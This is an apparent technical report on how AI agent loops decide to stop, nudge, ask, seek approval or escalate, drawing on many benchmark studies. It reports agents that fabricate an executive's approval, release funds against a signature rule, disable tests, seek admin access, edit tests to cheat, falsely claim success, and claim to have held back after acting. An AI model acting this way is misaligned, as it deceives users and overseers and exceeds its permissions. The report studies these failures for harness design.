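In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and the training program makes outputs from successful attempts more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a completed task gets a reward of 1, an unfinished one gets 0, and the program subtracts the average reward from each. If 60 percent of attempts succeed, a successful run scores +0.4. A run that ends early because the model sent a message without a tool call scores −0.6, so training makes that message less likely. An update sent with a tool call doesn't end the run, but it adds no reward.

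A successful run also ends with a text-only message, and training makes that message more likely. The model therefore learns to write text only at the end, rather than to avoid it altogether. This would explain why OpenAI warned that GPT-5-Codex wrote no preambles on its own and tended to stop when a prompt asked for one.

Several research papers describe training rules that encourage this behavior. In these papers, a "turn" is one model call, which this report calls a step.

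*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method for training models to reason with tools. The method subtracts 0.1 from the reward if the first step contains no tool call. The researchers chose the first step because the model had called a tool in that step in every run that used tools. A model that began with a plan and no tool call would lose reward even if the plan was good.

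*VideoZoomer* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos by zooming in on selected moments. Early in training, the model often guessed an answer without using the zoom tool, so the researchers added a bonus for calling it. They give the bonus only when the final answer is correct, to discourage pointless calls. A separate format reward requires every step to contain reasoning followed by either a tool call or an answer, so a message that only reports progress does not meet the requirement.

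Other researchers exclude such messages instead of penalising them. *SimpleTIR* (2025) defines a "void turn" as a step with neither a complete block of code to run nor a final answer. To keep training stable, it leaves out any run that contains one, because void turns tend to appear when the model's output is becoming erratic. As a side effect, the model is never rewarded for a successful run that includes a conversational turn.

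In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025), the model has three valid outputs at each step: a tool call, a marker that the request is complete, or a marker for an error it can't recover from. Responses without one of these don't contribute to training. The researchers allow 10 steps in training and up to 60 in testing, so the stopping behavior the model learns in training has to work in much longer runs.

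These papers show that researchers have rewarded tool calls without allowing conversation during the task. We can only infer that OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models in the same way, or that such training made GPT-5-Codex quiet.

Two examples limit this argument. OpenAI tuned GPT-5.3-Codex to write an update every one to three steps, so a developer can train a model to talk during long tasks by rewarding it and giving it a suitable format. Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates than Fable 5 but still sometimes ends a turn with "Next, I'll …", so training has not removed every message that cuts a task short. Training on ordinary conversations, where a user can reply "go ahead", may help preserve the habit of stopping to announce the next step.

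### Why developers keep the rule

Despite these problems, the no-tool-call rule has advantages. It needs no extra tool, marker or second model, and a developer can implement it in two lines of code. Wang and colleagues point out that a completion tool, the main alternative, still relies on the model's output to decide when to stop. Switching to one changes how the model signals that it has finished but doesn't make its judgment more reliable.

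The rule also works for conversation. A user may ask what `next_month` does, then ask the model to fix it, and then ask why February caused the failure. The first and last questions may need no tools, while the fix takes several steps. In all three cases, the turn ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

A third advantage is that the model can stop whenever it has a reason to. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5-Codex tells the model to stop immediately and ask the user if it notices unexpected changes to the files. This pause protects the user's work, and under the no-tool-call rule the model only has to write the question to stop. The same prompt has a mode for runs without a user, where pausing would leave the task unfinished. In that mode, the model must never ask for approval and must work around obstacles.

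Forcing the model to act can also cause problems. The GPT-4.1 guide warns that a model told to call a tool before responding may invent the arguments or leave them empty when it lacks the necessary information. OpenAI suggests letting it ask the user instead. In the date test, a model that had to call a tool at every step would have to run something even after the test had passed.

Developers can also keep the rule and add a condition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that accepts a text-only message as the end of the run only if there is no error and the agent's to-do list has no unfinished items. Otherwise it sends a nudge. In the date example, if the model had put "run the tests" on its list, the unfinished item would have kept the loop going after the model wrote that it would run them.

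## Ending the run only when the model calls a completion tool

In the opposite design, text alone never ends the run. The model must call a *completion tool*, usually named submit, finish or task_complete, and the loop continues after any other output. In the ten-line loop, the stopping rule becomes:

```
if output calls submit:
    return the submitted answer
if output contains no tool call:
    append nudge to record
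```

A *nudge* is a message that the harness inserts, usually in the user role, to get a stopped model to continue. The loop then calls the model as usual.

*ReAct Agent* is the guide to the general-purpose agent in Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. It explains why a developer might let only a completion tool end the run. A model may write "I'll now run the tests" without calling a tool. If only the `submit` tool can end the run, the harness can treat that message as a mistake and ask the model to continue.

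### The tool, the instruction and the nudge

The completion tool's arguments determine what the model can report when it finishes. Inspect's tool takes an answer, and GitHub's takes an optional summary. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave their coding agents a `task_complete` tool with three fields: a summary, a flag for whether the tests passed, and a reason if the agent could not verify its work. The third field lets a model end the run honestly without having succeeded, while a tool that accepts only an answer has no obvious place to report failure.

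Strands Agents' *strands.experimental.tools.stop.stop* describes an experimental stop tool that sets a flag, which the loop checks after running all the tools in the current output. If the model calls an edit tool and the stop tool together, the harness runs both, and the model never receives the result of the edit. In the Python version, such a run ends with the stop reason `tool_use` and the closing words are in the tool result, so a program that displays only the text of the last assistant message could show the user nothing.

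The loop's code isn't part of the model's input, so the prompt has to explain how to end the run. Inspect's default prompt includes an instruction to call submit once the task is complete and the model has an answer.

Inspect sends its default nudge only when the model's output has no tool call. The message begins, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and then asks the model to call submit if it believes it has finished. Developers can replace the nudge with their own function, but Inspect calls that function at every step and appends any text it returns, even after a successful tool call. A function that always returns text would therefore put user text after every tool result, the pattern that Anthropic links to empty replies.

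A developer who forces a tool call at every step, for example with OpenAI's `tool_choice: "required"`, doesn't need to nudge the model to make one. The model can still write a question alongside a tool call, but the harness will run the tool without waiting for an answer. The forced call also may not be useful, and a model with nothing left to do must either submit or find something else to run.

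### How the designs differ

GitHub Copilot's interactive mode ends a run when the model responds without calling a tool. Its autopilot mode, which is for unattended work, uses a completion tool called `task_complete`. If the model stops calling tools in autopilot mode and hasn't called `task_complete`, the harness adds a message telling it to "stop planning and start implementing". The message also tells the model not to declare completion while it has open questions, errors or remaining steps, and to make the decisions itself, try to resolve the errors and finish the steps.

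mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent, has no separate completion tool. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), the run ends when the output of a command starts with a marker such as `COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT`. In a similar loop from EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, the model prints that marker followed by its patch. Since the harness looks for the marker in command output, the model can mention it in a message without ending the run. *mini-swe-agent 工具与环境*, a Chinese-language guide to the code, shows that a reply with no tool call counts as a format error. The harness sends the model a reminder that every reply needs at least one call.

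Terminus 2 is the reference agent for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) shows that each reply is a JSON object with an analysis, a plan, commands and a completion flag. The model can therefore announce its next action in the plan without ending the run. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) adds that the run ends only when the model sets the flag in two consecutive replies, a rule meant to reduce premature stops.

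| Harness | What text alone does | What ends the run | What happens after a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect's react agent, with submit | Leaves the run open | A call to submit | A nudge to proceed or submit |
| Inspect's react agent, without submit | Ends the run | The first text-only message | Nothing, by default |
| Copilot, autopilot mode | Triggers a nudge | `task_complete`, a problem that blocks progress, the user, or an optional limit | A nudge to stop planning and finish the task |
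| mini-SWE-agent | Counts as a format error | The marker at the start of a command's output, or a limit on cost or steps | An error message with the correct format |
| Terminus 2 | Fills the analysis and plan fields | The completion flag in two replies in a row, or a limit | After a single mistaken flag, the run continues |
| Chen and colleagues' test harness | Uses up a step | `task_complete`, 80 steps, or three text-only replies in a row | The model gets another step, unless this was the third such reply |

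smolagents, with its `final_answer` tool, belongs with the completion-tool designs, and OpenHands with the no-tool-call rule.

Terminus 2 makes the model declare completion twice, but a model that is wrong the first time will often repeat the mistake because its input now includes its first declaration. The second declaration therefore prevents fewer errors than it would if the two were independent. In that case, a model that wrongly set the flag in 2 percent of replies would do so twice in a row only 0.04 percent of the time. The confirmation should catch careless declarations better than those based on a mistaken judgment that the task is done.

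Models also differ in whether they use a completion tool. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to write whole code repositories in 104 tasks. GPT-5 never called the finish tool in 84.5 percent of them, compared with 1.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. A thinking version of Qwen3 called it within 100 steps in 49.0 percent of tasks, which the benchmark counts as stopping early. Requiring a tool call therefore doesn't prevent models from stopping too soon. These models are more than a year old, but the gap between them shows why a harness with this rule also needs a limit on how long a run can last.

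### The date test with a submit tool

Suppose the model has made the faulty edit to `next_month`, which uses Python's `calendar` module without importing it. At step 4 it writes that it will run the tests, but it calls no tool.

| Step | The model's output | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Text: "I've updated next_month. I'll now run the tests." | A nudge |
| 5 | Call: run the test | An error: `calendar` is not defined |
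| 6 | Call: edit `dates.py` to import `calendar` | "File saved" |
| 7 | Call: run the test | "1 passed" |
| 8 | Call: submit, with a short report | None; the run ends |

The stray message that would have ended the run under the no-tool-call rule costs one extra model call here.

Nudges help more in long tasks. With a 1 percent chance of a stray text-only reply at each step, most 100-step runs would end early without nudges, but with them they need only about one extra call each. If the harness gives up after three text-only replies in a row, and the model repeats the slip 20 percent of the time, the chance of three in a row starting at any given step is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04 percent, so about 96 percent of runs get through 100 steps. In autopilot mode, GitHub charges for each continuation as if the user had sent another prompt. It recommends limiting continuations in unattended runs,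 and its example sets the limit at 10.

The rule works less well when the model stops for a good reason. Suppose it writes "Fixed. The test passes." but doesn't call submit. Inspect's nudge mentions submit, so the model can end the run at the next step. Under Copilot's nudge, the model isn't done until it has "fully completed the task", so it may look for more to do. It might rewrite neighboring functions that the user never mentioned. It might also find that `next_month` still fails in December, in which case the nudge would improve the result.

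Or the model's reply might be a question, such as "Should December roll over into the next year?" Copilot's nudge instructs the model to decide for itself. Rolling over is probably right, but the project might treat each year separately, in which case the code should return an error.

If `dates.py` is read-only and the model lacks permission to change that, it can't complete the task without help. If it explains the problem in a text-only message, the loop sends a nudge. The model can then keep trying, weaken the test, or call submit and describe the task as done. Unless the tool or its instructions allow for failure, the model can't end the run by honestly reporting the problem.

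Judging by the design alone, agents will therefore probably do more needless work, invent more assumptions and falsely declare tasks complete more often. Experiments have partly measured each of these effects.

### Extra work

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of agent failures, uses the term "termination miss" for an agent that produces its final answer and then keeps acting. Chen and colleagues created a similar problem in ImpasseBench, their benchmark of software repairs that something in the environment interrupts. In one condition, the bug the user reported is already gone, and the agent should say so and leave the code unchanged. Only 10.7 percent of runs did both. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit a limit in 54.9 percent of its runs in this condition, and GPT-5.6 Terra in none. Some of the failed runs may have left the code unchanged without reporting that the bug was gone.

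Models stopped much more reliably when there was a real bug to fix and nothing blocked the fix. Only 1.5 percent of those runs hit a limit, so most models call the completion tool once they have made a repair.

The agents did worse when they were stuck. Six of the benchmark's conditions, such as a source folder that only the administrator can change, need outside help. Chen and colleagues marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know this, which was step 7.5 on average. The agents then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0 percent of the agents ran into a limit. By step 5, one Gemini 3.5 Flash agent had been denied an edit, found that the administrator owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. It went on to seek administrator access and disable the failing test, and stopped only when its 80 steps ran out.

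The stopping rule alone can't explain this persistence, because every model had the same rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran into a limit in 90.4 percent of the runs that needed help, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always ended the run themselves. The completion tool also accepted unverified work, so the agents that continued could have ended the run honestly. Training probably explains much of the difference between models. None of these runs used the no-tool-call rule, which would have let a model stop just by explaining the problem.

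### Guesses in place of answers

There is less evidence on invented assumptions. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that the agent could complete only by breaking a workplace rule. In the *persistence* setting, the agent received instructions to finish the task and up to six nudges if it stopped before meeting the goal. The person who could approve an exception was always away.

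In one run, a regulatory filing still needed the chief financial officer's signature. The agent, running on Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, added a false note that the officer had approved the filing by email, submitted it, and presented the approval as fact in its final report. More commonly, agents convinced themselves that an exception applied. Another model reviewed 178 violations that occurred only with persistence. In 30 percent of them, the agent's stated reasons included an emergency exception, though no task met the conditions for one. In 20 percent, the agent assumed that the software would block any wrong action.

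These cases show that agents under pressure to finish sometimes invent permission. They don't show how often an agent guesses at an ordinary ambiguity, such as the December question, or whether it guesses more with a completion tool than without one. These experiments didn't test that part of the prediction, though it is partly true by design in autopilot mode, because GitHub nudges the model to make such decisions.

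### False declarations

A false declaration is easiest to spot when success is impossible. In 51.1 percent of the ImpasseBench runs that needed outside help, the model called `task_complete` but admitted that its work was unverified. Another 33.5 percent hit a limit. That leaves about 15 percent in which the model called `task_complete` without admitting this. For the larger Qwen3-Coder model, this last share was about a third.

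Chen and colleagues then added a second way to end the run, a tool called `escalate_to_human` that also files a request for help. Among the runs with enough evidence, the share hitting a limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. The share with an unsafe request, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. By the same subtraction as before, about 7 percent of runs ended in an unqualified `task_complete`, less than half the earlier share.

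Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found a similar effect in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. When agents could end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

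Both results fit the idea that models sometimes cheat or claim success because the loop offers no better exit. But in both experiments the new exit came with instructions on when to use it, and those instructions may have caused part of the effect by making failure acceptable. An exit also helps only if the model uses it. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 19.7 percent of the runs that needed it. A few agents gave up too early. In ten runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, the agent escalated without any repair. Nine of those runs used GPT-5.6 Terra.

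### Do nudges only repair slips?

One defence of this design is that a nudge only corrects a formatting error, giving the model another chance to make a tool call it left out by mistake. UK AISI takes this view, describing a missing call as "typically an oversight". This is surely right for messages like "I'll now run the tests".

The harness can't distinguish an oversight from a question, a refusal or a deliberate decision to stop, because it detects only that the output contains no tool call. A nudge meant for oversights would have to restart the model after one without pressuring it to continue in the other cases, and many nudges push harder than that. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which studies how far agents get in exploiting software vulnerabilities, uses a nudge to tell the model that it has "not exhausted your budget" and should aim for the highest capability still within reach.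 That makes sense in a study of the most a model can do, but unspent budget is a poor reason to continue a finished job.

Lee and colleagues also tested giving the model a chance to continue without telling it to. The first line of their full nudge tells the model that the message is automatic and not from the user, and the rest asks it to reread the task and "keep going". In a second version, they sent only the first line and left out the instructions to finish that the persistence condition gives at the start.

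| Condition | Median tool calls | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|
| No persistence | 22 | 18 |
| Opening line only, at each stop | 24 | 25 |
| Instructions to finish and full nudges | 41 | 40 |

When given the opening line alone, the agents made about seven more model calls but only two more tool calls, so they mostly answered the message without doing anything. This suggests that most of these stops weren't slips, because the line should have been enough to restart an agent that had stopped by mistake. The line alone also didn't significantly change the rate of rule violations in 23 of 24 comparisons. With full persistence, violations of rules in internal documents rose from 32.2 to 43.6 percent.

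One agent, using Gemma 4 12B, had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second nudge, it released the money through a procedure meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the signature rule in the request itself, the same model did not release the money after any of the six nudges.

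Half of the added violations happened before any nudge arrived, so the initial instructions to finish must account for those. The effect also varied widely between models. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7 percent of tasks and GLM 5.3 in 1.0 percent. Lee and colleagues gave every task a rule that made stopping short correct, so deliberate stops were far more common than in ordinary work. In a routine coding job, accidental stops may well outnumber deliberate ones. Their harness also checked whether the goal had been met, so the experiment tests nudges and instructions rather than completion tools.

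Nudges can also steer a model toward stopping. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for analysing DNA sequencing data whose open model tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. When the harness detected the repetition, it prompted the model to write a summary, which ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and comes from six sessions.

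A developer can also limit how many times the harness nudges the model. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), one comparison agent often got stuck searching, so after two nudges on the same task the harness recorded the task as unfinished and moved on.

These results support using a nudge that corrects the format and lists every option without recommending one. For the date test, it could read: "Your last message contained no tool call. To keep working, call a tool. If the task is done, call submit. If you need an answer or can't proceed, call ask_for_help." A model that had forgotten to run the tests would run them, and one facing a read-only file could say so and stop. None of these experiments tested that wording, and it works only if the harness provides an ask_for_help tool.

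## Asking, refusing and waiting inside a loop

The ten-line loop ends the same way whether the model reports finished work, asks what `next_month` should do in December, refuses, or explains that the task is impossible. The loop gives the model no way to wait, because every model call has to produce an output that either runs a tool or ends the turn.

Developers have built separate mechanisms for these cases:

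| Situation | How the harness represents it | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs an answer | A question tool | Pauses until the answer comes back as the tool result |
| An action needs permission | An approval rule attached to the tool | Halts before running the tool |
| A safety filter blocks the output | A refusal stop reason | Stops, retries or switches models |
| The task is unsafe or impossible | A quit action or an escalation tool | Ends without recording success |
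| A job takes a long time | A wait tool | Pauses until the job finishes |
| The user sends a correction mid-run | A user message inserted between steps | Continues with the message in the record |

### Questions as tool calls

In Anthropic's development kit, Claude can call the `AskUserQuestion` tool with one to four questions, each with two to four options. The harness passes the call to the developer's function, which shows the options to the user and returns the selection. For the date test, the options might be "Return January of the next year" and "Raise an error". Claude receives the choice as a tool result and continues in the same turn.

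For someone at the keyboard, a question asked through a tool call differs little from one asked in plain text. The difference matters more when another program is waiting for the agent to finish. A plain-text question ends the turn, so a script that commits the agent's changes at the end of each turn would commit a half-finished fix. A pending tool call keeps the turn open.

The call can stay pending indefinitely. If the user might take longer to reply than the process can keep running, the developer can have the process exit and resume later from the saved session. Claude can't ask this way if the developer supplies a custom list of tools that omits the question tool. It also can't do so from a subagent, a second agent that the main one starts for part of the job. A subagent that runs into the December question has to guess or raise it in its report to the main agent.

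### Pausing for approval

The AI SDK's loop halts if the model calls a tool that needs approval or one that has no `execute` function. In the second case, the developer has described the tool to the model but given the harness no code to run, so there is no result yet and the loop returns control to the application. The documentation includes an example of a completion tool, `done`, built this way. A developer could build a question tool the same way and send the user's answer back as the missing result. The application would then have to check the tool's name to tell whether the agent has finished or is waiting for a reply, because the loop halts the same way in both cases.

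The developer writes an approval rule that the harness applies to each tool call. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* lists four outcomes: run the tool normally, approve it automatically and record the approval, deny it, or ask the user. The sample rule for a payment tool denies calls from anyone who isn't an administrator, requires the user's approval for amounts over 1,000 and allows smaller payments.

Manual approval takes two runs. If a user asks the agent to delete `temp.txt`, the first run ends with an approval request, without deleting the file. The application collects the user's decision, adds it to the record and calls the agent again. If the user approved, the tool then runs. If not, the model receives the denial and continues without the result. It may request the same action again, so the documentation suggests instructing it not to retry. Anthropic's kit also lets the user give a reason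 for a denial or change the arguments before approving.

Something has to store the record between the two runs. In the usual web setup, the user's browser sends it back, so a tampered browser could add an approval that nobody gave. The AI SDK has an experimental option for signing requests to prevent this. Some approvals also take far longer than any single process can run. Cloudflare says the typical wait for its workflow approvals is months or years.

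### Refusals and tasks the agent should abandon

A refusal can come from a safety filter or from the model itself, and the harness receives each in a different form. When a filter blocks an output, Inspect records the stop reason `content_filter`. Its react agent then stops by default, and the task usually scores zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this zero is indistinguishable from one caused by a genuine failure. A developer can have Inspect raise an error instead, or pass the request to another Claude model.

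The react agent can also retry after a refusal. With `retry_refusals=3`, it gives up only after four refusals in a row at the same step. UK AISI recommends this for requests near a filter's decision boundary, where the same request may get through on another attempt. Retries can make a large difference in long runs. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of steps and blocks each retry half the time. Without retries, 37 percent of 100-step runs would get through. With up to three retries per step, 88 percent would.

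When the model itself refuses, it writes an ordinary text-only message with no filter label. Inspect's default loop then sends its usual nudge to continue, even if the refusal was right. In a chat, a refusal normally stands until the user replies.

An agent that should abandon a task needs a way to end the run without claiming success. The escalation tool in ImpasseBench helped, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the instructions that came with it. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the two in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They tested 12 models with three prompts on 144 scenarios in which a harmless request leaves out something important, such as which of several people should get access to a house. The first was a standard ReAct prompt, the second added that the agent could quit at any time, and the third said it must quit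 if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

Every agent could already stop, because the quit action used the same "Final Answer" ending as any other run. Only the wording of the prompt changed. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the instruction to quit when in doubt raised it by 0.39, so much of the benefit came from telling the agent when to quit. The stronger prompt lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03.

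The models behind these averages differed widely. With the strongest prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23, while Llama 3.1 8B quit less than 1 percent and became no safer. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.18 to 0.87. Most models scored only about 1 for helpfulness to begin with, so they had little helpfulness to lose by quitting. Every scenario was underspecified, so the study can't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon a clear task.

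### Waiting for slow jobs and receiving new messages

An agent can wait for a ten-minute test suite by running it in an ordinary tool call. The harness calls the model again when the result arrives. This fails if the tool's time limit is shorter than ten minutes, and the agent can't do anything else while it waits.

The agent could instead start the tests in the background and check on them every 30 seconds. If the record starts at 50,000 tokens and grows by 200 after each check, the agent would send about 1.04 million input tokens over 20 checks. It would also reach the AI SDK's default limit of 20 steps. At any check, the model might write "The tests are still running, so I'll look again shortly" without calling a tool, which would end the run before the tests finish.

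A wait tool replaces the repeated checks with one call. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes a version for GPT-6 Astra and later models. The developer marks a slow tool as asynchronous, so the model can keep working after calling it. In OpenAI's example, the model starts two price lookups and gives each a name. When it is ready to compare the prices, it calls `wait_for_tasks` with both names, and the harness pauses the loop until both lookups finish. The harness returns the prices before the status of the wait, so the model has the prices when it resumes. The wait tool isn't built in, so the developer has to write it.

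The same design works for questions. The model could ask about December, then fix the January case and run the test while the user thinks. It would have to wait for the answer only before writing the code for December. If the user never replies, the wait could last forever. OpenAI recommends returning an explicit "no answer" result in that case so that the model can decide what to do.

Users also send messages unprompted while the loop is running. The AI SDK's experimental *steering* feature inserts such a message after the current step's tools have finished. In the documentation's example, a user who asked about the weather in Paris adds, "I meant Paris, Texas." If a message is waiting when the model produces its final answer, the loop runs for another step instead of stopping.

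The harness reports a message as undelivered if it arrives after the loop has ended, reached a stop condition or halted for an approval. If someone responds to an approval request by typing a correction, the model may therefore not receive it unless the application passes the text along separately.

### Written policies on when to ask

None of these mechanisms settles when the model should use them. That depends on its training and on the developer's instructions. OpenAI has published sample policies for several generations of models, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, the GPT-5.4 guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*:

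| Model | Proceed without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, for coding | On the most reasonable assumption, recorded for the user afterwards | Never, to confirm or clarify an assumption |
| GPT-5.4 | When the user's intent is clear and the next step is reversible and low-risk | Before irreversible steps or external effects, or when sensitive information or an outcome-changing choice is missing |
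| GPT-5.6 | For local changes and harmless checks, if the user asked for a change | Before external writes, destructive actions, purchases or a material expansion of the task |
| GPT-6.2 | On reasonable, reversible assumptions, stated to the user | When the scope changes significantly, the model is blocked, the user has to decide something, or an action is irreversible or destructive |

The GPT-5 prompt looks far more permissive than the GPT-5.4 policy. It tells the agent to proceed because "you can always adjust later", which holds for code under version control but not for a sent email. OpenAI gives the prompt as one example of how to control an agent's eagerness. The longer GPT-5 prompting guide contains nearly the same prompt, then adds that an agent should ask the user at much lower levels of uncertainty when using payment and file-deletion tools than when using search tools. The GPT-5.4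 policy mostly makes explicit a condition, reversibility, that was implicit in the earlier prompt.

They differ more on choices that change the outcome. Under the GPT-5 prompt, the model would make December roll over into January and mention it at the end. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 policy is harder to apply. The edit is easy to undo, which favors proceeding, but the choice determines whether other code receives a date or an error, and that difference may be material enough to require a question. Two runs of the same model could reasonably make different decisions about whether to ask.

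OpenAI also warns that repeating "ask first" in a GPT-5.6 prompt can make the model request approval for safe, expected actions, so it advises stating each rule once. GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and most of the sample prompts for it encourage it to act.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar problem with GPT-5, which sometimes stopped during long tasks to ask for clarification or next steps. Cursor's developers told the model that users would see its edits as proposed changes they could reject, so it should attempt the plan instead of asking whether to proceed. Users then decide after the work is done instead of before. This suits an editor, where rejecting a change takes a click, but it would be a bad policy for a tool that sends payments.

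### Whether agents ask and stop when they should

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) removes information from the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and compares agents that can question the user with agents that can't. Being able to ask questions improved performance by up to 74 percent, though that is the best case, on tasks that lacked important details by design.

To get that benefit, the agent has to notice that something is missing. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that leave this decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Its method searches broadly for possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. It would keep "Should December roll over?" but drop "Do you prefer short variable names?" With a limit of five questions, the method beat three others on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a score that penalises both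 missed and needless questions. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands with the same model.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) scores asking good questions separately from using the answers, because they are separate skills. Agents question a simulated client about 100 new software projects before they build anything, and a project counts as a success only if it passes every acceptance test. In the date test, by contrast, the agent discovers the December problem only after reading the code.

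*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of problem with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the sound task and refuses or asks about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random has an expected score of at most 25 percent.

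Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. On average, the models handled 80.6 percent of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1 percent of the tasks they should have stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting. Labs have since released newer models, but Liu and colleagues found little sign that being good at completing tasks makes a model good at stopping. A model that completed the sound task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the paired task.

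The runs in which the agent should have stopped ended in four ways:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and told the user | 59.9% |
| The agent went ahead and raised no objection | 19.7% |
| The agent held back but didn't clearly refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| The agent went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The third outcome is a problem for any harness that uses the no-tool-call rule, because the run ends the same way a successful one does. The fourth is rare but worse. When a user gave contradictory instructions for cancelling and rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the flight before noticing the contradiction. A late refusal in a chat leaves the user with a wrong answer at most, but here the traveller would have lost the seat. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was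 too low.

In tasks where the problem came up during the work, 74 percent of failures happened after a tool result had revealed it. Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67 percent of those pairs, and worst when sources conflicted, at 28 percent. They refused about as often when the task would change data as when it only called for a report (63 against 62 percent), so they were no more careful when mistakes would be harder to undo.

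Liu and colleagues describe a parallel study in which Luo and colleagues made some tasks in existing shopping, terminal and question-answering benchmarks impossible, then measured whether agents stopped and how quickly. Speed matters because an agent can end with an honest report and still waste most of its run, as often happened in ImpasseBench.

### The cost of a question and the cost of a wrong guess

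Let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, *W* the loss from a wrong guess and *A* the loss from asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when *pW* > *A*, or *p* > *A*/*W*.

Suppose the December question takes two minutes of the user's time and a wrong guess takes 20 minutes to find and repair. The agent should then ask the user whenever its guess has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If a misdirected payment would be as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, the threshold drops to 0.2 percent. This reasoning underlies OpenAI's advice to set different thresholds for different tools.

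The time lost by asking also depends on the loop. If the agent asks about December at 11 p.m. and waits until 7 a.m., it loses eight hours, and guessing is better however unsure the agent is. If there is other work to do overnight, asking asynchronously loses less time because the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a threshold for asking the user in the prompt. Before each action, the model rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, where 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. If the rating reaches the threshold, the model must ask. The developer can tune the threshold, but a model that overlooks a contradiction will probably also rate the request as clear.

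Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude stopped during Claude Code sessions. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), followed by clarifying a request (13 percent) and getting approval (11 percent). Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself classified the sessions, and Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

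Claude Code asks users to approve every action by default, but many turn this off. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to prefer watching the work and stepping in when necessary over approving each action.

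Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8 percent of tool calls through its public interface were irreversible, so an approval rule for those calls alone would pause the agent about once in 125 calls. That is a strong argument for asking before irreversible steps, and for enforcing the rule in the harness, since the agents in AgentAbstain were no more cautious when their actions would change data. The rule is easy to write for a tool that only deletes files and much harder for a shell that runs any command. It also wouldn't prompt the agent to ask the December question, because saving an edit to `dates.py` is harmless and reversible. In that case, the agent has to notice for itself that the user may have a preference.

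## How well models judge that a task is finished

A model can end a run by writing a text-only message or calling a completion tool, and it can misjudge when to do so in two ways. It can carry on after finishing, which is a termination miss, or stop before the task is fully complete, which *Diagnosing with Insights* calls "premature termination". In the date test, a model that stopped right after its edit would terminate prematurely, while one that kept rereading `dates.py` after the test had passed would miss its termination.

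A model can stop too early without misleading the user, for example if it writes "I couldn't get the test to pass." The user is worse off if the model writes that the test passes when it doesn't, because then there seems to be nothing left to check.

### How often "done" is false

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term *false success* for an agent's claim to have completed a task that it failed, and looked for it in 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Software checks the final state of each run, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent says. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended in false success. For example, an airline agent might confirm a $686 refund when the database contains no refund.

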